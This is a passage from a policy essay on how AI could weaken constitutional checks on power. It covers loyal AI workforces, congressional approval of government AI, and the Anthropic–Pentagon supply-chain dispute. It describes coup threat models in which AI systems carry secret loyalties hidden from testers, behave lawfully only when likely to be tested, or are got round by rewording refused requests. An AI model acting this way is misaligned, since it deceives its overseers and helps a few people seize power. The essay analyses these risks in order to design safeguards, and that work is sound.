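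Congress has more leverage before it creates an AI regulator than after. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that took regulatory power away, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both houses to reclaim it. Any limits on a regulator's powers should go into the statute that creates it.

### Four conditions for a working check

A check on power over AI has to meet four conditions. The people who operate the check need information about what the developer or agency is doing, from a source it doesn't control. They need the means to block or correct a decision before it does harm. Slaughter waited 15 months for a ruling, and a court that took that long to rule on a dangerous release would be too late. They need a motive, such as a career or reputation that suffers if they let an abuse pass. And they need independence, so that the people they might refuse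 can't fire them, cut their budget or buy them off.

| Body | Information | Means | Motive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests some models | Cannot block a release itself | Professional reputation | Weak: answers to the White House |
| Congress | Hearings and subpoenas | Laws, budgets, subpoenas | Strongest against the other party's president | Strong: separate elections |
| Federal courts | Mostly what the parties bring | Binding orders, often slow | Defending the law and their own authority | Strong: life tenure |
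| A developer's own safety team | Close knowledge of the model | Whatever management allows | Mixed: safety, pay and the firm's success | Weak: management can dismiss them |

The people who know most about a model usually work for the developer or the executive branch, while people whose jobs are secure learn about it secondhand. A law could require government testers to send their results to Congress at the same time as to the White House. It would also have to protect the testers from being fired, because an official who can fire them can stop the reports.

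## How AI replaces the people on whom constitutional checks depend

A president depends on other people to carry out orders, and they can refuse, delay, resign or talk to a reporter. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that this dependence has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. In 1952, Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would find the presidency nothing like the Army. Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office, Truman said, "And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein explains that one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in 400 agencies. Some of them stall or quietly resist, and others never learn what the president wants.

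If AI did those people's work, the remaining protection would depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed and whether they ever refused.

### Why rulers need other people

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need help from soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse. American soldiers must refuse certain illegal orders, including ones from the president. Civil servants have a similar right to refuse, though its extent is unclear. Anyone who carries out an illegal order also risks prosecution, perhaps under the next president.

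Government employees meet most of the conditions for a working check. They find out about an order because somebody has to give it to them, they can block it by not acting, and they have their own reasons to do so. They are not fully independent, since a superior can often dismiss or transfer them, but replacing hundreds of reluctant people takes time and attracts attention.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI does the work of 18 of them, only two people need to comply, and the chance that both do is 81%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, automation could remove most of this check even if some people kept their jobs.

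### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could let a very small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to a single leader, meaning its makers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state is the lawful commander of the military, so a demand for obedience sounds reasonable.

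AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Forethought thinks these would most likely serve an executive at a leading developer. If AI were doing most of the developer's research, the executive could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, some of which the military might use. Military testers would then be looking for a loyalty that generations of AI systems had helped to conceal.

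The third danger is exclusive access. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress sped up, a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Developers will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many of their own employees, so a few executives or officials might have that advantage to themselves. Rival groups could still check each other if they all had similar AI.

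Each development makes the others more likely. An executive with an openly loyal AI workforce could use it to create secretly loyal AI systems, and exclusive access to the best AI would make those secret loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. Secretly loyal systems could also perform badly for everyone except the person they served, effectively giving that person exclusive access.

These dangers come from both governments and developers. A head of state could more easily demand that AI systems be openly loyal, while a developer could more easily hide a secret loyalty in them. Giving the government control of all frontier AI might protect the country from a treacherous company executive, but it would make a treacherous president more dangerous. Forethought accepts that a central project could reduce racing and improve security, but advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other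 risks. With only one project, no outsider would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and a flaw in those systems could affect the whole government.

Forethought's argument rests on scenarios and on a forecast that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Direct evidence for secret loyalties was limited when the report appeared in April 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because their leaders kept other forces from intervening, so a coup doesn't require full automation of the military.

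### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

Rozenshtein's lecture describes five mechanisms that could concentrate power in the presidency using the AI of 2025 or the following few years. The argument doesn't require AI that outperforms the best experts.

Emergency powers would expand because AI makes attacks on power grids and banks easier. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies, and courts usually defer to the president in a crisis. Past crises ended, but a constant threat of AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers indefinitely.

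Law enforcement would also become far more thorough. Officials now ignore most minor violations because they lack the time to pursue them, and Congress has set harsh penalties on the assumption that most violations will be ignored. An AI system could find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start a case against each of them. Selective enforcement may be a greater political danger than the universal enforcement Rozenshtein worries about, because a government could search everyone's records for crimes and prosecute only its opponents.

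The president could use AI to flood the public with personalized messages, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not limit what the government itself can say. People overseeing national security would face what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box," in which AI that even its designers cannot fully explain is used inside operations that the government keeps secret. A cyberattack might also be over before Congress, or even the president, knew about it.

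While those four mechanisms increase what a president can do, the fifth increases the president's control over how the government does it. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then require officials to run their memos and decisions past it. Staff could periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct its mistakes. Officials would then have a presidential "opinion" on thousands of matters that no president has time to consider. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's legal power to fire agency heads, and a model like this would extend presidential control to the staff below them.

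As a small real example, the lecture reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, used an open model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. It adds that the team used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential, based on their accounts of their week. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein was less certain about the second project and admitted not knowing how far it got.

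DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, replies in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that Rozenshtein has the flow of information backwards. DiNapoli expects the greatest gain in power to come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office. Separate AI agents might handle defense, diplomacy and the treasury using classified and public data, and the president would consult them through one interface. Most current restrictions on government use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some records of what the president asked. Congress could also make funding for the model conditional on keeping full logs.

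Officials have some power over a president because they know things the president doesn't. A president could weaken that power by combining two AI models, one that would read everything officials wrote to find out who was stalling, and another that would tell the staff what to do instead. But a president who relied on such models could also lose good advice. DiNapoli warns that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, could create "a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government."

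Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn what a president wants. The interview's example is a September 2025 strike on a boat off Venezuela, in which American forces attacked a second time. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike, while Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it. If a president's wishes are that hard to establish afterwards, they will be hard for a model to predict. Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to do better than the existing chain of officials, and that it would help most with routine decisions that no political appointee is watching. Goldsmith also doubts that the government is competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes this about the complete system, but thinks an agency could already build a model to score asylum applications and adjust how strict it is.

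Goldsmith's more basic objection is that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so closer presidential control may be an improvement. This is a fair point about lawful policies, since officials who resist a policy that voters chose don't protect democracy merely by slowing the president down. The objection is much weaker when the order is illegal or its purpose is to keep the president in office. The best remedy would let an elected president govern efficiently while preserving other people's ability to refuse to carry out abuses and to expose them.

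### Leaks, courts and the other branches

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe how AI could affect four existing safeguards, including resistance inside the government and leaks. Resistance would weaken because an AI system doesn't fear prosecution or object to an order on moral grounds unless its designers give it some equivalent. Leaks would become rarer. People inside the government exposed the My Lai massacre, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and, in Edward Snowden's case, government surveillance. Government AI will have to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial work.

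Court review would be less effective because AI can act quickly and on a large scale. A judge can block an illegal program before it takes effect, but if the harm is done within an afternoon, the victims can only sue for compensation, which is hard to get from the federal government. Victims also may not know whom to sue, since an AI system that hacked a politician's accounts, for example, could hide its connection to the government.

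Congress and the courts can use AI too, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect the executive to gain more unless laws prevent it. The president can make one decision for the whole executive branch, whereas Congress has hundreds of members in competing parties. The executive also performs many more tasks that AI could take over. And AI depends on data centers and model weights, which are easier for a central authority to control than the skills of millions of people. Their expectation is a hypothesis about how the technology will develop, and cheap, capable models that anyone could run would weaken the argument about central control. Such models would do less to reduce the president's advantage in making decisions, because members of Congress would still have to agree before Congress could act.

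### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would serve its users but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", a system that breaks the law whenever that benefits the person or body it works for.

Punishing abuses afterwards may not be enough. If a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, the prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the federal law covers only a "person", the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and some states are immune from such claims. Congress could allow suits against governments for what their AI does, but compensation would not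 restore the prisoner's sight. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also questions whether sanctions would deter AI agents, whose motivations may be very different from people's.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose having evaluators test each AI agent before the government uses it in a sensitive role, and barring any agent that scores too low. A model that reliably follows the law could be a stronger check than a human workforce, because every copy would refuse an illegal order, whereas a determined leader can search for the few officials willing to break the law.

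Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will reliably follow the law. In its critique of law-following AI, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that a system might learn to behave lawfully only when it is likely to be tested. Users can also reword a refused request and try again, whereas a human official who receives an illegal request may report it. If the system refuses an unlawful request 99% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Forethought recommends logging how people use such systems and having others review the logs, which would make repeated attempts riskier.

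Somebody must also decide what the law means. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If government AI had to accept them, a president could remove the AI's legal limits by issuing a memo. Designers could instead train the AI to predict how a court would rule, but many legal questions about the executive never reach a court. And if it obeyed every new court ruling immediately, one trial judge could change the behavior of the whole government. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

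Judges would need limits too. If a supreme court baselessly claimed all the powers of government today, soldiers and officials would probably ignore it. Forethought points out that AI trained to defer completely to a court would obey, so the court could stage a coup. The possibility that soldiers and officials will refuse to obey is an unwritten check on every branch, and any replacement for it would also have to restrain every branch.

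Even AI that obeyed the law perfectly would leave gaps, because people sometimes refuse lawful orders they think are wrong, and many steps toward one-party rule could be legal. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI will be good at finding loopholes. Scholars at a 2025 workshop raised the opposite concern, that AI might apply some laws too strictly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Designers would also have to choose whether the AI reads a law literally or follows its purpose, and every copy would apply that choice.

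Keeping people in the jobs that would be most dangerous to automate would avoid some of these problems. Forethought tentatively suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues are wary of wider bans because AI could improve public services, foreign governments may adopt it anyway, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. Requiring a person to approve each decision is a possible compromise, though Rozenshtein warns that it could become a rubber stamp. One official who approves thousands of recommendations a day provides little oversight, so it would be better to have several people with time to examine a few important decisions.

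### Approval by Congress before the government uses AI

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve certain government AI systems one at a time. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice the designers will make, but it can examine a finished system and reject it.

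The process would have six steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", areas where abuse would threaten the constitutional order. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A statute bans AI in those areas unless Congress has approved it. Testing would be exempt, and so would narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many officials. Employees and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.
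3. The executive develops and tests a prototype with a generous budget, and consults the relevant committees as it goes.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal that covers the models, the safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
5. Congress negotiates changes and approves the system by passing an ordinary law. The law could include an expiry date and reporting duties, and could cancel the approval if the executive broke its conditions.
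6. Committees check that the government stays within the approval. The ban continues to apply to every other system.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that would combine intelligence, camera footage, mortgage applications and data the government has bought. It would look for possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. Such a system might catch thousands of criminals, but a malicious administration could also use it to examine every opponent and ignore every ally, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

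Congress would need its own experts because it could not safely rely on executive bodies for information, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is now CAISSI. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, with separate staffs for the majority and minority parties and some shared nonpartisan experts. The office would run its own tests, check the quality of tests run by others, and let members try prototypes. Some of its staff would have security clearances to examine classified systems. The minority staff would be especially useful when the president's party controlled Congress and congressional leaders had little interest in finding faults.

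O'Keefe thinks it is reasonable to worry that Congress is gridlocked and ill-equipped to judge complicated technology, and that useful systems might never enter service if it couldn't agree. But O'Keefe finds it hard to see how AI could transform the executive branch without disaster unless Congress oversaw it more aggressively. Congress has exercised such detailed control before. Early Congresses decided how many troops the army had and what they ate, and Congress still takes a close interest in major defense purchases. O'Keefe doesn't expect CAIRO alone to make Congress more active, and calls it a possible first step.

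This answer is stronger than it first appears because it changes what happens when Congress deadlocks. At present, deadlock leaves the executive free to use AI as it likes. Under O'Keefe's ban, deadlock would leave people in charge of prosecutions and domestic intelligence until the president won enough support. Investigations would be slower and would miss some criminals. That seems acceptable for the few functions on the list, but it would become less acceptable if Congress kept adding more.

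The gridlock objection is stronger when it comes to passing the ban, because a president would probably veto it and Rozenshtein finds it hard to imagine a majority large enough to override the veto. Congress might have a better chance if it attached the ban to a spending bill that the president needed. Withdrawing an approval could also require a veto-proof majority, so every approval should expire after a few years. O'Keefe, by contrast, suggests expiry dates mainly for particularly risky systems.

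Enforcement is another weakness. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon officials. Penalties for suppliers might work better, since a company has to consider civil suits and the next administration. The ban would also need to protect officials and contractors who report a prohibited system, because nobody can enforce it against a system they don't know about.

### AI for legislatures and courts

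Congress and the courts could also use AI to keep up with the executive. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise several possibilities as research questions. Government AI might send committees automatic updates, comply with subpoenas and court orders without waiting for an official, or report serious abuses to Congress. Other tools could help members draft bills quickly or help judges understand technical evidence. Courts often defer to the executive because of its greater expertise, and they would have less reason to if they had comparable AI.

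Automatic reporting is the most promising of these because it would replace some of the information that now comes from leaks. Its scope would have to be set carefully, since reporting too much would expose legitimate secrets and reporting too little would give Congress false confidence. The executive would have a strong incentive to weaken the system, so someone outside the executive would have to test it regularly.

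Faster drafting would help Congress less, since its members disagree about much more than wording. Rozenshtein similarly argues that legislators and judges could understand AI perfectly well and still defer to the president. The main problem for courts is time. AI could help a judge read the evidence in an urgent case, but the judge would still have to hear both sides. A law could instead require the government to wait before AI took irreversible actions, so that a judge had a chance to stop them.

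The other branches would also need access to AI as good as the executive's. Forethought recommends sharing powerful strategic capabilities with legislators from all the major parties whenever developers don't release them publicly. The administration's informal power to delay releases could make that difficult, because Congress might have to wait for models that the White House was already using. And if all three branches relied on the same developer, a hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect them all. Buying from several developers would reduce that risk, as long as their systems didn't share an underlying model.

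Developers can also restrain the government through their contracts. Forethought favors terms of service that forbid abuses, because a government cannot change them without the company's consent. But the government can pressure the company to consent, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

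## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute as a test of checks on the executive

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop those bans, the Pentagon formally labeled the company a risk to national security.

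The bans were only a promise in a contract. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, explained in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. It also could not change a model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

### From contract to blacklist

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

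Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

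The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

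Some agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

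In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and violated administrative law. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* illustrates how far the measures went beyond military needs. Under them, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design a website, and a company that used Claude for a customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

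Lin's final ruling, on August 27, rested on several grounds. One was the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Another was due process, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. This mattered because Michael had also claimed in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, which the government later stopped defending.

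Lin also found that the designation violated Section 3252. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and openly insisting on a contract term does neither. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors.

Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim. It argued that Trump had no authority to order a government-wide ban, but Lin held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic still won in San Francisco because of its own rights and the limits Congress had set by statute.

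The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Clearinghouse court database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

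In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Katsas held that the person's motive is irrelevant, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military would need new versions.

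The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Because the Pentagon needed to act quickly, it could hear Anthropic's objections after the exclusion instead of before.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate, deceptive subversion because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On this reading, a contractor that honestly enforces its published restrictions is not a supply-chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

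The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted a wider law. But the majority's reading has few limits, because most software suppliers build some restrictions into their products and could tighten them in the next version.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagree about why the government acted, and evidence supports both views. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation to the contract terms, which supports Katsas. Forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work would not have protected any military system, which supports Lin's view that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also had to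 explain the wider bans.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on November 20, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

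### Who could refuse and who could block

| Who | Power in the dispute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuse the new terms | Kept its bans but lost military business |
| Rival developers | Refuse the same terms | OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon |
| Pentagon's intelligence under secretary | Assess the risk before any Section 3252 designation | Michael wrote the assessment instead |
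| San Francisco court | Block penalties, but not order purchases | Blocked three measures |
| D.C. Circuit | Block the designation under the 2018 law | Refused in April and September |
| Congress | Demand information or change the law | Received notices after Hegseth had decided |

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but neither it nor the courts could block what the Pentagon wanted to do. The lawsuits were about the penalty for refusing, so even if Anthropic had won every claim, the Pentagon could still have bought another company's model and used it for the purposes Anthropic had banned.

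Lin's injunction came 27 days after the first announcements, which was quick for a court, but Anthropic was already losing customers by then. The injunction still prevented much of the damage. The D.C. Circuit took nearly seven months to reach its final decision, and the designation remained in force throughout.

The safeguards inside the executive branch failed earlier. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the contract talks. Instead, Michael, who was leading those talks, wrote it. Michael told the court in a statement that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not amended the rule. The assessment was clearly not independent, because the official judging whether Anthropic was dangerous was also trying to win a negotiation with it.

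Congress had tried to oversee such decisions through Section 3252, which requires the secretary to tell several committees which less drastic measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and Lin found that Congress did not ask for more. A duty to notify Congress does little if an incomplete notice has no consequences, so the law could make a designation lapse after 60 days unless the committees had received a full explanation. The new Democratic majorities could also subpoena the contracts the Pentagon has signed with Anthropic's rivals.

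### Substitutable suppliers

A developer's refusal restrains the buyer only if no other supplier will do the work. Punishing one developer for refusing can therefore weaken the restraint by making others less likely to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals could replace the developer, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing too. The chance that both refuse, leaving the buyer with no supplier, is 25%. If seeing the first developer punished lowers each rival's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that both refuse falls to 4%.

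Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Because Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, OpenAI very probably accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, though it may have obtained other protections. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei mocked as "safety theater" in a memo to employees. As a competitor, he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the court record doesn't establish what the safety layer could prevent.

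Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, but only in their personal capacities, so they could not bind their employers. Henderson noted that the next supplier would be in a weaker position than Anthropic had been, because it would know that refusing could bring the same designation.

Having several developers protects the government from depending on one company, which also makes any one company's refusal easier to get around. Anthropic had more influence when it offered something others did not. In April, it gave government partners access to Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. Amodei held what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Less than two months earlier, Trump had written that the government didn't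 need or want Anthropic's technology.

Being irreplaceable also puts a supplier at risk, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows. A government that can find another supplier has little reason to force the first one to cooperate. It has the strongest reason to use compulsion when it can't find another, because the supplier's refusal could then stop it.

### The case for each side

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a war's funding, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If suppliers may decide which lawful operations their products support, military policy will depend partly on the opinions of the people who run those companies. Those opinions could be much worse than Anthropic's; an executive with investments abroad, for example, might forbid the military to use a model against a particular country. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's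 Ruling*, argues on practical grounds that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but commanders need certainty about a system on which a mission depends.

Michael's memo cited such an incident, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company did nothing to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike having to wonder whether a supplier will object. The concern will grow as AI takes over more military work, because a supplier's restrictions will affect more decisions.

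This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which it was always free to do, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A designation also publicly accuses the company and frightens its other customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition argues the D.C. Circuit has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an interest in describing the decision that way, but other companies are worried too. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what could make them a supply-chain risk.

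Punishing a supplier for refusing also deprives the public of information. Voters and Congress learned what the Pentagon was asking for because Anthropic refused, even though the refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from seeking unrestricted AI. Companies that expect a designation will tend to settle such disagreements quietly or avoid raising them.

The two principles can mostly coexist, because the government can be free to stop buying from a company without being free to punish it. Subcontractors are the difficult case, because many defense companies build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could cancel its contract with Anthropic and still depend on Claude. Katsas accepted that a "clean break" was simpler than examining every contractor's use. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could deal with the problem. The Pentagon could also have given Anthropic a chance to respond,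 then told contractors which systems must not contain Claude, without calling the company a security threat.

Neither a supplier nor the Pentagon should set the permanent limits on military AI. "Any lawful use" is a less firm limit than it sounds because the executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and because, as Amodei argued, surveillance law predates these systems. Congress could ban particular uses by statute, or require its approval before the government deploys certain systems, as in O'Keefe's advice-and-consent proposal, which cites this dispute. A statutory ban would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching to a more willing developer.

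## Federalism: states and the national government as checks on each other

Every public official who might have restrained the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic worked for the federal government. State officials owe their jobs to voters in their own states, and the president can't dismiss them or cut their pay, so they meet Madison's test of independence better than almost any federal official. But they have authority over only some of the issues that matter, and Congress can take much of that authority away.

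### How states restrain a national government

Madison's "double security" in Federalist 51 comes from dividing power twice, first between national and state governments and then among the branches of each. Citizens can turn to one level of government for protection from the other. Federalist 46 explains that state officials could resist by refusing to cooperate with federal officers, and that the federal government would hardly want to confront several large neighboring states that did this together. The Supreme Court later gave such refusals legal protection when it held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program.

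One state's refusal may achieve little, so the states have to act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, by the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), uses a game to explain when people will join forces against a ruler. The ruler violates the rights of two groups, and each group decides whether to challenge the ruler or submit. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge works only if both groups join it.

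The numbers below are illustrative but follow the structure of Weingast's game. Suppose the groups are two states. Each state's payoff is 8 if the ruler respects its rights and 2 if the ruler violates them. Challenging the ruler lowers a state's payoff by 1, whether or not the challenge works. State A's payoff is listed first.

| | State B challenges | State B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| State A challenges | 7, 7 | 1, 2 |
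| State A acquiesces | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. If both states challenge, neither gains by dropping out, since it would save 1 but lose 6. If both acquiesce, neither gains by challenging alone, since it would lose 1 and get nothing in return. Both states prefer the first outcome, but they can end up in the second if each expects the other to acquiesce. A state should challenge if it thinks the chance that the other will join is greater than one in six. If the ruler can increase what a state loses by challenging from 1 to 3, that threshold rises to one in two.

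States therefore need to agree on what counts as a violation. If the limits on the ruler are vague, one state may see an abuse where the other sees ordinary politics, and neither can count on the other's help. Weingast thought a constitution could solve this problem by setting limits that everyone recognizes.

A clever ruler would violate the rights of only one state. The other state has a payoff of 8 and would lose 1 by helping, so in a single round it stays out and the victim gives in. It has a reason to help only if the game continues and it may need help itself. If it looks one round ahead and assumes that a state that refuses to help will get none, it gains by helping when its chance of being the next victim is above one in five.

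States can also restrain the national government by showing that another policy works. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". With frontier AI, states can find out how quickly developers can report accidents, or whether outside auditors notice anything the company missed. They can't easily find out which law best prevents catastrophes, because years might pass without one even under a bad law. The first failure could also harm people far outside the state.

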